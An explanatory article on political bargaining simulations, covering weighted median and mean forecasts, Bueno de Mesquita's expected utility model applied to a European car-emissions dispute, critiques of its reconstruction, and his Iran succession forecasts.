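# Simulating bargaining among many actors whose influence depends on their capabilities

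## Positions, salience and capability: what the models are made of

Bargaining simulations are computer models that forecast how a group will settle a question when its members want different outcomes and differ in influence. The question may be the date a regulation takes effect, the size of a subsidy or the terms of a treaty. An analyst lists the parties and gives each a few numbers, and a program calculates who gets whom to change position and what outcome the group reaches. Political scientists have published such forecasts since the 1980s. The underlying theory goes back to Duncan Black's 1948 work on committee voting and John Nash's 1950 work on how bargainers divide a gain.

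Formal votes often come late in such decisions. Achen (2006), in *Institutional realism and bargaining models*, divides government decision-making into a first stage of bargaining with few rules and a second in which legal procedures settle any remaining disagreement. A group with many votes in the second stage has more influence in the first. Bargaining simulations deal mainly with the first stage and usually include voting rights in a general measure of strength.

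### The inputs

An actor is a person, group, government or company that the analyst treats as one bargainer with one position on each issue. Lobbyists, religious scholars or rural peasants can all be actors if they affect the result, even if they take no part in the negotiations. *An introduction to the KAPSARC Toolkit for Behavioral Analysis (KTAB)* (Wise, Lester and Efird, 2015) is the guide to a free modelling package from a Saudi energy research centre. It suggests splitting a body whose members want different outcomes into several actors, and treating a ruler who only repeats a counsellor's opinions as a single actor with the counsellor.

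The issue scale is a line, often from 0 to 100, covering every possible outcome of one question, and an actor's position is the point it supports. Analysts record the position an actor brings into the talks, not the outcome they expect it to accept, because the model is meant to predict the concessions. Authors differ on whether the position must be sincere. Wise and colleagues use whatever position the actor publicly stands by, while *Outcomes of collective decisions with externalities predicted* (Dijkstra, Van Assen and Stokman, 2008) uses the outcome the actor likes best.

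Capability is an actor's potential influence on the outcome if it used everything it had, including votes, money, office, allies and the ability to obstruct. Some authors call it power, resources or influence. Only the ratios between scores matter, but allies' scores must sum to the alliance's combined capability. Wise and colleagues illustrate this with a leader who scores 100 and two equal subordinates. If neither subordinate can block the leader alone but the pair can do so easily, each might score 70. If the pair can only just block the leader, each scores 50, and if they fail even together, perhaps 45. Because each score affects the strength of every coalition the actor might join, capability can be the hardest input to calibrate.

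Salience is how much an issue matters to an actor, and so what share of its capability it will use on that issue. A finance ministry may be able to block a plan for fishing quotas but not try because the issue matters little to it. Multiplying capability by salience gives effective power, the weight an actor brings to one issue. An actor with capability 100 and salience 0.2 has the same effective power as one with capability 20 and salience 1.

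That multiplication is a contestable assumption. *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer) reviews a long dispute over whether superior resources bring success in bargaining. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that weakness can help, because a negotiator whose parliament would reject a bad deal can refuse it more credibly than one who is free to accept it. Effective power captures this advantage only if the analyst has already raised the constrained negotiator's capability score.

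Analysts get these numbers from people who know the case, and most models assume that the actors know the numbers too. In the models that Dijkstra and colleagues compare, every actor's position, salience and capability are common knowledge.

### When one line can stand for an issue

The possible outcomes must have an order that everyone recognises. A dispute over state control of an economy meets this condition if the options run from a free market, through a system in which farmers deliver a quota and sell the surplus, to full state direction. If the dispute is over which of four cities should host an agency, the options have no such order. Wise and colleagues add that the question must be narrow enough for an expert to place each actor without answering "it depends".

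Distances on the scale should also be meaningful. A move from 25 to 50 should change about as much for the actors as a move from 50 to 75, and the actors should roughly agree on what each point would bring. An analyst who spaces the options evenly because they make a neat list is assuming, without evidence, that the differences between them are equal.

Finally, each actor must like outcomes less the further they lie from its own position in either direction. Black called such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of them rises to one peak and falls on both sides. One side may fall faster than the other, so an actor at 40 could prefer 70 to 30, but it cannot prefer 80 to 70. A minister who likes half a bridge less than either a proper bridge or none violates this condition.

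Many disputes need a separate line for each of several issues. Dijkstra and colleagues require that an actor's position on one issue not restrict its position on another, and that the issues together cover the whole dispute. But positions on a dozen tax questions may all follow from one attitude to redistribution. *Multidimensional Bargaining Using KTAB* (Wise, Lester and Efird, 2016) recommends modelling the single underlying issue in such cases.

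### The weighted median

Take an invented dispute among three actors.

| Actor | Position | Capability | Salience | Effective power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 40 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The weighted median is the position with no more than half of all effective power on either side of it. The total here is 1.5, so half is 0.75. Counting from the left, A contributes 0.5 and B brings the sum to 1.1, which exceeds 0.75, so the weighted median is B's position, 40. It has 0.5 to its left and 0.4 to its right.

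Black's median voter theorem is the reason for treating this point as a forecast. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, states the theorem for an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences who choose by simple majority among points on one line. The median voter's favourite point then beats every other point in a head-to-head vote. With an even number of voters, there may be a short interval of unbeaten points and no single winner.

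To carry the result over to bargaining, Wise and colleagues replace votes with effective power and add the condition that an actor choosing between two options puts its whole weight behind the one it prefers, however slight the preference. The proof compares the median, 40, with points on either side. Everyone at 40 or to the left prefers 40 to any point on its right, such as 50, and by the definition of the median they hold at least half the weight. Here they hold 1.1 against C's 0.4. B and C prefer 40 to 30, and together they outweigh A by 1.0 to 0.5. The same reasoning shows how a group reaches the median. If the talks stand at 70, a proposal of 60 defeats it, and 50 defeats 60, so somebody always has a reason to propose a point nearer to 40 until the group arrives there. In *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem*, Cho and Duggan (2003) reached a similar result for a formal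 bargaining game on one line. As the players become more patient, the proposals that can pass converge on the median.

B has the lowest capability of the three but gets exactly what it wants, partly because of its salience and partly because of the position it happens to hold. The philosopher Brian Barry distinguished this kind of luck from power. Schneider and colleagues use the distinction to warn against inferring influence from outcomes, because an outcome may be close to what an actor wants even if the actor had no effect on it.

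The condition about full weight suits a committee, where raising a hand takes no effort. It suits lobbying or a military deployment less well, because these take effort and actors exert little when little is at stake. The restriction to one line matters even more. Miller explains that with two issues at once, different majorities usually prefer different alternatives to any given proposal, so there is generally no point that beats all the rest and majority choices can cycle. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found a partial substitute. Under certain conditions, the mean voter's favourite outcome is unbeatable in several dimensions if a change requires a 64 percent majority.

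### The weighted mean

The weighted mean is the average of all positions, each counted by its actor's effective power. Writing *c* for capability, *s* for salience and *x* for position, and summing over the actors:

O = Σ *c* *s* *x* / Σ *c* *s*

In the example, the formula gives (0.5 × 0 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100) / 1.5 = 64 / 1.5, or 42.7. Researchers on the European Union call it the compromise model. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) describe it as a computationally simple variant of the Nash bargaining solution that had forecast Union decisions better than models of the formal procedure.

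An actor's gain from an outcome is its utility under that outcome minus its utility under no agreement. The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product of all the actors' gains. A proposal that gives any actor almost no gain has a product near zero, which pushes the solution towards compromise. Schneider and colleagues account for differences in strength with the asymmetric version, in which each gain is raised to the power of the actor's capability.

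The step from there to an average takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose an actor's loss from outcome O is its salience times the squared distance, *s*(O − *x*)², and that failure would cost every actor the same large amount, D. Its gain is then D − *s*(O − *x*)². The product of the gains is largest where its logarithm is largest, and the logarithm is the sum over actors of *c* log(D − *s*(O − *x*)²). When D is large compared with the losses, log(D − *z*) is very nearly log D − *z*/D. Maximising the sum therefore comes down to minimising

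Σ *c* *s* (O − *x*)²

and the point that minimises a weighted sum of squared distances is the weighted mean. The product of capability and salience, which looked like a convenience when it defined effective power, drops out of the derivation.

Dijkstra and colleagues credit the general result to Achen and state that it holds when failure is very unattractive and the actors are averse to risk. Squared losses make the actors risk-averse, since each further step away from an actor's position adds a larger loss than the last. The approximation stays fairly close even when failure is less unattractive. If each actor in the example loses only as much from failure as a fully attentive actor would lose from an outcome at the opposite end of the scale, the exact Nash solution is 43.9, compared with the approximate 42.7. If the loss from failure is ten times as large, the exact solution is 42.8.

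Unequal losses from failure cause larger errors. If D differs between actors, each weight becomes *c* *s* / D, so an actor who loses little without a deal pulls the result further towards itself. The compromise model omits this effect. The omission may be harmless in a legislature where everyone dreads deadlock, but it matters when one government would gladly walk away.

If an actor's loss grows with plain distance instead of squared distance, the same algebra leads to minimizing the weighted sum of absolute distances, and the solution is the weighted median. Forecasting with the weighted median therefore assumes that an actor minds each further step away from its position equally, while forecasting with the weighted mean assumes that it minds later steps more. On related grounds, Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, objected to pairing the Nash solution with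 linear utility because the combination rules out compromises one would expect to see. Braack, Henning and Ziesmer (2023) arrived at the mean differently. In their model, legislators choose partly at random, and proposals settle, on each dimension separately, at a weighted mean of what the legislators want.

The two forecasts also respond differently to errors. Moving C from 100 to 80 leaves the median at 40 but lowers the mean from 42.7 to 37.3, because the median depends only on the order of the actors, while the mean requires accurate distances between them. Averaging also gives actors a reason to exaggerate. If B knew that the group would average, it could claim to want 33.3 and get exactly 40.

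On real data, the choice of rule can matter more than anything else. Wise and colleagues used figures that Bruce Bueno de Mesquita published in 1984 for fifteen Iranian factions, with positions on a scale from 0 (a free market) to 1 (complete government control). The weighted median was 0.87. When actors spent effort in proportion to what was at stake and all counted equally, the winning position was 0.48. When they were weighted by effective power, the winner was 0.87, which beat 1.00 by only 49.43 to 49.13. Bending the utility curves slightly, so that small concessions were a little more painful, changed the winner to 1.00, which was Bueno de Mesquita's own forecast. The weighted mean of the same figures is about 0.77.

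### What simulation adds

Both formulas go straight from opening positions to an outcome. A simulation also models the bargaining in between, so it needs an account of how actors influence one another. Dijkstra and colleagues name three processes. In persuasion, convincing information changes what actors want or how much they care, and they treat the weighted mean as a model of this process across the whole group. In logrolling, two actors trade support on different issues, which Frans Stokman's exchange model represents. In enforcement, an actor gives way under pressure. Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility model represents this process, with actors challenging one another when they expect to gain.

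Wise and colleagues describe the general cycle, which starts from the collected data. In each turn, the actors assess how they would fare under the available options, look for others worth influencing, and make proposals to them. A resolution step then sets the new positions, from which the next turn begins. An actor may back its second choice if that option is more likely to win and would block something worse. In the simplest version, each actor picks its next position separately, and the run stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no actor can do better by moving alone.

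Suppose that C, in the invented dispute, threatens B with a damaging fight and B moves from 40 to 60. B and C now form a coalition with 1.0 of the 1.5 units of effective power. The weighted median rises to 60 and the weighted mean to 50.7. A, which could tolerate 40, has a new reason to make B an offer. Neither formula can produce this sequence from the opening positions. The usefulness of simulating it depends on whether the rules for threats and concessions resemble what negotiators do, and each added rule is another possible source of error.

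These simulations are agent-based: each actor is a separate unit in the program, with its own data and decisions, and the outcome emerges from the actors' dealings with one another. The term more often refers to models of traffic, epidemics or segregated neighbourhoods, in which thousands of nearly interchangeable agents follow simple local rules and the modeller studies the resulting pattern. A bargaining simulation typically has between a handful and several dozen actors. Each represents an identifiable party, takes account of the others' aims and strength, and is bound by the same final decision. Wise and colleagues exclude markets from what their models can address because, although a market price also results from many individual choices, buyers and sellers mostly respond to their own circumstances and do not build coalitions. With so few actors, an error about one of them can change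 the result considerably. Misplacing B at 70 in the three-actor dispute moves the weighted median by 30 points, whereas a mistake about one driver in ten thousand has almost no effect on a traffic model.

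## A European deadline for car emissions: the expected utility model step by step

Ten governments in the European Community disagreed about how many years to wait before applying new emission standards to medium-sized cars. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, used their dispute to demonstrate his expected utility model, which represents bargaining as a series of challenges and concessions between pairs of actors. The demonstration appeared in *European Community decision making*, a 1994 book he wrote with Eldersveld and colleagues.

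The model is well known for a claimed hit rate of about 90 percent, but Bueno de Mesquita did not publish its computer code. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011), Scholz, Calbert and Smith reconstructed the algorithm from papers and books he had written since 1980. They worked at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation and wanted to know whether software agents could be based on the model. Their reconstruction covers every step, though they had to guess at several.

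### Ten countries at three positions

The table gives the inputs from the 1994 chapter, as Scholz and colleagues reprint them, and adds effective power in the last column. Each position is the delay, in years, that a country supported when talks opened.

| Country | Position | Capability | Salience | Effective power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 0.16 | 80 | 12.8 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 0.08 | 80 | 6.4 |
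| Denmark | 4 | 0.05 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Luxembourg | 4 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Greece | 7 | 0.08 | 70 | 5.6 |
| Belgium | 7 | 0.08 | 40 | 3.2 |
| Ireland | 7 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| UK | 10 | 0.16 | 90 | 14.4 |
| France | 10 | 0.16 | 60 | 9.6 |
| Italy | 10 | 0.16 | 60 | 9.6 |

The countries at 4 years have 24.8 units of effective power between them, those at 7 have 9.3, and those at 10 have 33.6, for a total of 67.7. The weighted mean is therefore

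(24.8 × 4 + 9.3 × 7 + 33.6 × 10) / 67.7 = 7.39 years.

The running sum, counted up from 4, passes half of the total (33.85) at 7, so the weighted median is 7 years. This result holds only narrowly, because the group at 10 is just 0.25 units short of half.

### The chance that a challenge succeeds

In each contest, country A considers demanding that country B adopt A's position. The other countries take sides. Each one supports whichever of the two positions lies closer to its own, and the strength of its support, which Bueno de Mesquita calls its votes, is its effective power multiplied by how much closer that position is. A's chance of winning is the share of all votes that go to A's position:

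*P* = votes for A's position / (votes for A's position + votes for B's position)

Suppose Germany, at 4 years, challenges France, at 10. The four countries at 4 each prefer Germany's position by six years, which gives 24.8 × 6 = 148.8 votes. The three at 10 prefer France's by the same distance, which gives 33.6 × 6 = 201.6 votes. Belgium, Greece and Ireland are halfway between the two positions and contribute no votes. Germany's chance of winning is 148.8/350.4, or 0.42.

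The same calculation gives 7 years a 0.63 chance of beating 4 years. Its chance against 10 years is only 0.504, from 102.3 votes to 100.8. The program searches for the position that wins all such comparisons and treats it as the median. When votes are proportional to distance, that position is always the weighted median.

Luxembourg has the same 0.42 chance against France as Germany does, because the formula counts the support of everyone who prefers 4 years to 10, whichever of them issues the challenge. Third parties give this support automatically and lose nothing by giving it. In the earliest versions of the model, *P* was the chance of winning a two-sided fight, and a separate term added the contribution of third parties. Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman dropped that term in 1986 because it made the results depend on the number of countries in the system, and they moved third-party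 support into *P*.

### Whether to challenge

*A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) represents A's decision as a small tree. If A challenges B, B resists with a probability equal to its salience and otherwise gives in. Germany, with a salience of 80, would resist 80 percent of the time. If B resists, A wins with probability *P*, and the loser faces having to adopt the winner's position.

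If A holds back, B stays where it is with probability *Q*. With probability 1 − *Q*, B moves towards the weighted median on its own, and *T* is the probability that this move helps A. If the median lies between the two countries, the move brings B closer to A, so *T* is 1. If B lies between A and the median, the move takes B further from A, so *T* is 0. If A lies between B and the median, *T* depends on how far B moves.

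A's expected utility from the contest is the value of challenging minus the value of holding back. With *s* for B's salience, now as a fraction of 1, and *U* for the utility to A of each result, it is

*E* = *s*[*P* *U*(success) + (1 − *P*) *U*(failure)] + (1 − *s*) *U*(success) − *Q* *U*(no change) − (1 − *Q*)[*T* *U*(better) + (1 − *T*) *U*(worse)]

A challenges B if *E* is above zero. The utilities depend on *d*, the distance between the two countries as a fraction of the whole range of positions, which is six years here, and on an exponent *r* for A's attitude to risk. Scholz and colleagues reconstruct the main ones as

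*U*(success) = 2 − 4(0.5 − 0.5*d*)ʳ

*U*(failure) = 2 − 4(0.5 + 0.5*d*)ʳ

*U*(no change) = 2 − 4(0.5)ʳ

The program first sets *r* to 1 for everyone. Success is then worth 2*d*, failure −2*d*, and no change 0. Scholz and colleagues also set *Q* to 1, which means that a country left unchallenged never moves. The last bracket disappears, and the long equation reduces to

*E* = 2*d*[1 − 2*s*(1 − *P*)]

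For Germany's challenge to France, *d* is 1, *s* is 0.6 and *P* is 0.42, so *E* is 0.62 and the challenge is worth making. The UK holds the same position as France, but its salience of 0.9 makes it more likely to resist. That difference alone lowers *E* to −0.07, so Germany does not challenge the UK. Germany's own strength affects these results only as part of the total support for 4 years.

### Attitudes to risk and the second pass

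Bueno de Mesquita's way of estimating *r* comes from his work on war. In 1985 he proposed measuring a state's security by how much its adversaries expected to gain from challenging it. He assumed that a state had chosen safe policies because it disliked risk if its adversaries expected to gain little, and that it was willing to take risks if they expected to gain a lot.

To apply this, the program adds up the expected utilities of all the other actors' challenges against actor *i*. Call the total *V*. Scholz and colleagues compare it with the highest and lowest totals that any actor has:

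*R* = (2*V* − *V*max − *V*min) / (*V*max − *V*min)

*r* = (1 − *R*/3) / (1 + *R*/3)

The most exposed actor has an *R* of 1 and an *r* of 0.5, while the most secure has an *R* of −1 and an *r* of 2. Suppose an actor challenges a rival at the opposite end of the issue scale, and the rival is certain to resist. If the challenger's *r* is 2, success raises its utility by 1 over the status quo and failure lowers it by 3, so it needs a 75 percent chance of winning. If its *r* is 0.5, success raises its utility by 2.83 and failure lowers it by 1.17, so it needs only a 29 percent chance.

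With *Q* set to 1, these formulas give exponents of 2 for the UK, 1.12 for Germany and 0.5 for Luxembourg in the car data. Differences in salience explain much of the spread. A country that cares little about an issue seldom resists, so the other actors all expect to gain by challenging it. In the formula, this exposure counts as evidence that the country likes to take risks. That inference was originally applied to states' choices of military allies, where it might make sense. It is harder to defend for Luxembourg's position on car emissions, because indifference explains the exposure just as well.

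The program then recalculates every expected utility with the new exponents and uses the results to determine which actors move.

### From expected utilities to concessions

Each pair of countries now has two numbers, one for what each side expects to gain or lose by challenging the other. If both are positive, both sides expect to gain from a fight, and the result is conflict. If both are negative, neither side challenges, and the result is stalemate. If only one is positive, the side with the negative number is the weaker one. It offers a compromise if its expected loss is smaller than the other side's expected gain. If its loss is larger, it capitulates and moves all the way to the other side's position.

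Scholz and colleagues found no single publication that explained how to turn these categories into numbers. For compromises they followed a sentence in the 1994 chapter, which gives the size of the concession as

distance between the two positions × |weaker side's *E*| / stronger side's *E*

Bueno de Mesquita wrote that the outcome of a conflict is uncertain. In the reconstruction, the side with the lower expected utility usually moves to the other's position.

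The next table applies these rules to four contests from the car data, with *Q* set to 1. The numbers in each pair are in the same order as the countries' names.

| Contest | First pass | Second pass | Result of second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | 0.62, 0.64 | 0.46, 0.62 | Conflict favouring France |
| Germany and the UK | −0.07, 0.64 | −0.23, −0.36 | Stalemate |
| Greece and the UK | 0.11, 0.29 | −0.04, 0.04 | Compromise, with Greece moving to 9.5 |
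| Luxembourg and the UK | −0.07, 1.66 | 0.76, 0.66 | Conflict favouring Luxembourg |

The risk adjustment changes the type of result in three of the four cases. Before the adjustment, Germany would have offered the UK a compromise and moved its position by two-thirds of a year, but the adjustment makes the UK too cautious to challenge Germany.

Greece's concession shows that a small change in expected utility can greatly change the result. Greece's expected loss and the UK's expected gain are both close to zero, yet Greece gives up 2.5 of the 3 years between them because the size of a concession depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. If the UK's expected gain had been 0.05 lower, the contest would have been a stalemate and Greece would have stayed at 7.

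The contest between Luxembourg and the UK is even stranger. The UK has 24 times Luxembourg's effective power and cares far more about the issue, but Luxembourg comes out ahead because the formulas make it the boldest of the ten countries and the UK the most timid. Under the reconstructed rule for conflicts, pressure from Luxembourg would make the UK drop from 10 years to 4, which is hard to imagine in practice.

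### Choosing among offers

A country may receive several demands in the same round but can accept only one. In a 1997 account quoted by Scholz and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita wrote that actors who are better able to enforce their proposals get them accepted, and that "given equally enforceable proposals, players move the least that they can". Scholz and colleagues turned this into two rules. If all the offers are equally enforceable, an actor takes the one that requires the smallest move. Otherwise, it is more likely to yield to the challenger with the highest expected utility.

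On the second pass, the choice of rule changes Germany's new position by three years. Germany loses its conflicts with Greece, which wants it at 7, and with France and Italy, which want it at 10. It goes to 7 if it makes the smallest move, but to 10 if it yields to the strongest challenger, because France's expected utility is 0.62 and Greece's is 0.28. Germany has almost a fifth of all the effective power in the dispute, so this difference can change the forecast.

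In Bueno de Mesquita's verbal account, actors sometimes move without being pressured. thirdwave's *Predicting Politics* (2022), a web page of extracts from Bueno de Mesquita's book of the same name, includes a passage on the credit that politicians gain from brokering a deal. An actor who values that credit enough will cross to the other side of the median without being forced. The equations that Scholz and colleagues recovered contain no term for this motive.

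Once every actor has chosen, the program records the new positions and starts another round, with capability and salience unchanged. It recounts the votes, finds the new median and recalculates the exponents. According to the extracts on thirdwave's page, bargaining ends when the median shifts so little between rounds that further talks are not worthwhile, given how heavily the actors discount the future. Under majority rule, the median at that point is the forecast. Scholz and colleagues instead ran their version for a fixed number of rounds.

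### The published forecasts and the outcome

In the 1994 chapter, Bueno de Mesquita forecast a delay of 8.35 years. He added that if the governments were willing to accept slightly longer talks, the forecast would rise to 9.05 years and stay there. The governments settled on 8.833 years, or eight years and ten months.

| Forecast | Years | Distance from outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted median of opening positions | 7 | 1.83 |
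| Weighted mean of opening positions | 7.39 | 1.44 |
| Expected utility model, first forecast | 8.35 | 0.48 |
| Expected utility model, longer talks | 9.05 | 0.22 |

Both of the model's figures were much closer to the actual settlement than either baseline. The baselines put the outcome near the centre of the opening positions. The model predicted that the countries wanting a long delay would pull the others towards them, and the settlement did end up on their side of the centre.

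One case is weak evidence, though. The chapter reports the forecasts together with the outcome, so readers could not see them beforehand. It also gives two forecasts, one on each side of the outcome, and the choice between them depends on how patient the governments were, which the input table does not record. Someone who knew only that 7 and 10 were nearly tied could have guessed the midpoint, 8.5, and come closer to the outcome than the first forecast.

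Bueno de Mesquita built the model for disputes in which coercion is possible. He expects it to do less well where the same actors meet repeatedly and trade favours across issues, as European governments do.

### Rebuilding the model

Scholz and colleagues had trouble working from the published descriptions. Symbols changed from paper to paper, and some had no definition. One formula for utilities would have required a fractional power of a negative number, so they corrected its scaling. The 1997 paper reversed the subscripts in the definition of risk, contradicting the reasoning behind the definition, so they used the 1985 version. They inferred the meaning of *T* from scattered remarks.

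They also calculated only two expected utilities for each pair, one for each side's view of its own challenge. Bueno de Mesquita describes four, because each side also estimates how the other sees the contest. In his account, actors know one another's capability, salience and position but not how the others see their risks and opportunities, so these estimates can be wrong.

To check their version, Scholz and colleagues compared it with three graphs in the 1994 chapter. Each graph shows the contests between one country and the others, with one side's expected utility on each axis. The axes divide the graph into four quadrants, one for conflict, one for stalemate, and one for each side having the upper hand. The published graphs show the countries' names but do not mark exact points, so Scholz and colleagues could check only whether each name fell in the right quadrant.

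The graphs for Belgium and France matched completely, but the one for the Netherlands did not. Scholz and colleagues concluded that the original was wrong, because the published graph matched their results for Luxembourg. They may be right, since mislabelling a graph is a common mistake and Luxembourg and the Netherlands shared a position. But Scholz and colleagues settled on this explanation after seeing the mismatch, and with ten countries to choose from, a match with any one of them is less surprising than a match with the country named on the label.

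### How unlikely was the match?

Scholz and colleagues put the probability of matching nine countries on one graph by chance at (1/4)⁹, or about four in a million. This calculation treats each country as an independent draw with four equally likely results. They say the chance of replicating the results as closely as they did is "much less than one in one million".

In the car data, the nine points on Belgium's graph are not independent draws. Two of the nine countries share Belgium's position, so their contests with Belgium have nothing at stake, both expected utilities are zero, and their points lie where the axes cross, outside any quadrant. The other seven hold only two positions. Countries that share a position are equally far from Belgium and have the same chance of beating it. They differ only in salience and in the exponent, which is derived largely from salience. If each of these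 two positions counts as one draw, the chance of matching the graph is 1 in 16. France's graph has the same structure, so the chance of matching both is 1 in 256.

The quadrants are not equally likely either. With *Q* at 1, the reconstructed equations give both sides positive expected utilities in all seven of Belgium's contests with countries at other positions, and in all seven of France's. If the graphs follow the equations, all of those points lie in the conflict quadrant, and a one-line rule that everybody always expects to gain from a challenge would have matched every point in both graphs. The equations also put all of Luxembourg's contests in that quadrant. For the Netherlands, they give a stalemate with the UK, so the Dutch graph was the only one of the three that could be used to distinguish the reconstruction from the one-line rule, and the reconstruction did not match it.

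The forecasts are a better test because they are exact numbers. In the reconstruction, the median after the first round was 8.4 years, close to the published 8.35. In the second round it rose to 9.9, compared with a published 9.05. Scholz and colleagues had evidently recovered something similar to the original model, but the gap of almost a year in the second round suggests that at least one rule was different.

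### An arbitrary parameter and an unstable median

The 1994 chapter gives no value for *Q*, the probability that an unchallenged country stays where it is. Bueno de Mesquita had used 1 in 1985 and 0.5 in 1986. Scholz and colleagues chose 1 to reproduce the graphs. When they changed it to 0.5, the results were very different, and Greece and Belgium moved to other quadrants on the graph for the Netherlands.

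Germany's challenge to France shows how this can happen. With *Q* at 1 and no risk adjustment, the challenge had an expected utility of 0.62. With *Q* at 0.5, Germany has a reason to wait, because France may move towards the median of 7 without being challenged. In the reconstruction, that move is worth 1.5 to Germany. Subtracting half of this, 0.75, lowers the expected utility of a challenge to −0.13, so Germany does not make one.

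The figure of 1.5 is doubtful. The reconstructed formula adds France's distance from Germany to the median's distance from Germany, although Germany gains the difference between them. If the median were at 5 instead of 7, France would end up closer to Germany, yet the formula would give its move a value of only 1.17. Using the difference would make France's move to 7 worth 1.0, and Germany would still challenge, with an expected utility of 0.12. Some of the sensitivity to *Q* may therefore come from the reconstruction and not from the original program.

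In his 2011 article, Bueno de Mesquita gives *Q* a value of 0.5 when there is no independent measure of it. If the 1994 program also used 0.5, the reconstruction matched the program's graphs with the wrong value of *Q*, so some other part of the reconstruction must also be wrong. If the program used 1, a reader who followed the 2011 article would get different results from the same data.

Scholz and colleagues had less success reproducing a second published example. It comes from *A decision making model* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1997), which explains the logic of the same model and describes it as a practical tool that gives up some theoretical purity. They say the paper differs from the 1994 chapter only in this detailed example, which they call the "Sultan" problem. Their algorithm's results were very different from the published ones, whether *Q* was 1 or 0.5. Its success on the first example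 may therefore be due to choices that happened to suit that example.

The forecast for car emissions also failed to settle. Scholz and colleagues ran eight rounds:

| Round | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The median held at 9.9 for four rounds, fell by two and a half years and then climbed again. The algorithm has no apparent mechanism that would make it converge. The mean stayed between 7.3 and 7.6 throughout, close to where it began, so the countries were changing positions without moving much as a group. With only ten actors, one large country crossing the middle can shift the median a long way.

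Bueno de Mesquita's rule of stopping when the median shifts little would have missed the later changes. The median did not move between the second and third rounds, so the program would have stopped there and reported 9.9 years, 1.07 years from the outcome. Running seven rounds would have given 8.8, an almost perfect forecast. When the median moves this much, when to stop can matter as much as the theory of bargaining, and an analyst who picks the round after learning the outcome can make the model look very accurate.

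### Published mathematics and private code

Bueno de Mesquita had already answered the complaint about secrecy. In a newspaper passage that Scholz and colleagues quote, he said that he could not release the code because his former firm owned it, but that his papers and books contained enough of the mathematics for anyone to build something close to his model. Scholz and colleagues regard their own work as proof that the publications are sufficient, though they also complain of significant errors and obfuscation in them.

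Rahimi and Eftekhari (2014), in *Preana*, also built a forecasting program on the same model, and they report that they reproduced Bueno de Mesquita's results using two of his case studies. Like the first team, they built something close to the model but had to supply missing parts themselves, recreating features of the algorithm that "have not been revealed in literature".

"Something close" is a weak standard when the results change with one unstated parameter. It also falls short of a standard that Bueno de Mesquita has set for others. One of his requirements for a forecasting method, in *Judging Judgment* (2010), is that people can learn it well enough to repeat its success. Someone who gets 9.9 years where he got 9.05 cannot tell which program departs from the published theory. Scholz and colleagues concluded that it was too early to build software agents on the model.

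Lucas and Payne, in *Usefulness of Agent-Based Simulation in Testing Collective Decision-Making Models*, rebuilt four models of group decisions from published descriptions because researchers in the field rarely share their code. They argue that prose descriptions are seldom complete enough to determine what a program does, and they tested how the number of decimal places the computer kept affected the models' behavior. In the expected utility model, rounding can change which actors move. When expected utilities are rounded to one decimal place, those of Greece and the UK on the second pass are both zero, and Greece keeps its position instead of conceding two and a half years.

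## Forecasts on Iran and the claim of 90 percent accuracy

Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini led Iran from the 1979 revolution until his death in June 1989. In the 1984 article *Forecasting Policy Decisions*, Bueno de Mesquita used the expected utility model to forecast Iranian politics after Khomeini. The forecast became one of the best-known examples of the model's success. Analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also used the model, and the claim that it is right 90 percent of the time comes from their experience.

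### Khomeini's successors

The 1984 article used data on fifteen factions to forecast complete government control of the economy, but it became famous for its forecast about Khomeini's succession. According to a *Science News* account quoted on the web page *Bruce Bueno de Mesquita* (2009), Bueno de Mesquita predicted that Ali Khamenei and "a little-known cleric" named Rafsanjani would succeed Khomeini as Iran's leaders. The account says most experts thought this very unlikely because Khomeini had designated someone else.

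The two men did take over in 1989. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that selects Iran's supreme leader, chose Khamenei the day after Khomeini died, and voters elected Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani president that summer.

The *Science News* account makes the forecast look more surprising than it was. Khamenei was already president in 1984, and Rafsanjani was speaker of parliament. In an undated assessment written while Khomeini was alive, the CIA called Rafsanjani the most influential figure in the country after Khomeini. Hossein-Ali Montazeri was the designated successor, but MERIP's *Iran and the Gulf War* (2013) dates the announcement of his selection to 1985, a year after the forecast. He was already the favourite in 1984, so Bueno de Mesquita did disagree with a common view. But anyone who expected the two most powerful officeholders below Khomeini to lead the country after him would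 have named the same pair.

Which office each man would hold would have been much harder to foresee. Iran's constitution reserved the supreme leadership for the most senior religious scholars, and Khamenei was not one of them. He could become supreme leader only after Khomeini broke with Montazeri in March 1989 and the state dropped the requirement. A forecast that both men would rise to lead Iran does not specify that Khamenei would hold the higher post.

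It is also unclear how a model built on an issue scale can name leaders, since candidates for an office have no natural order. Stanley Feder, a CIA political analyst, described an indirect method in a passage that Bueno de Mesquita quotes. An analyst compares the forecast outcome with the head of government's position, and the leader is vulnerable if the two are far apart. By the same reasoning, politicians close to the forecast outcome should gain. The CIA assessment reports that Khamenei and Rafsanjani both favoured centralising the economy, so their rise would fit the model's economic forecast.

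That economic forecast was less accurate. The state and foundations close to it kept control of much of the economy after 1989, but Rafsanjani's government began selling state companies and easing controls on prices and trade. Policy moved away from the end of the scale that the model had predicted.

### Policon and Factions

Bueno de Mesquita founded a company called Policon in 1981 with two fellow political scientists, Jacek Kugler and A. F. K. Organski. They later renamed it Decision Insights. CIA analysts used the method under the names Policon and Factions. Feder described the results in *Factions and Policon*, an article for the agency's internal journal that became public in 1995.

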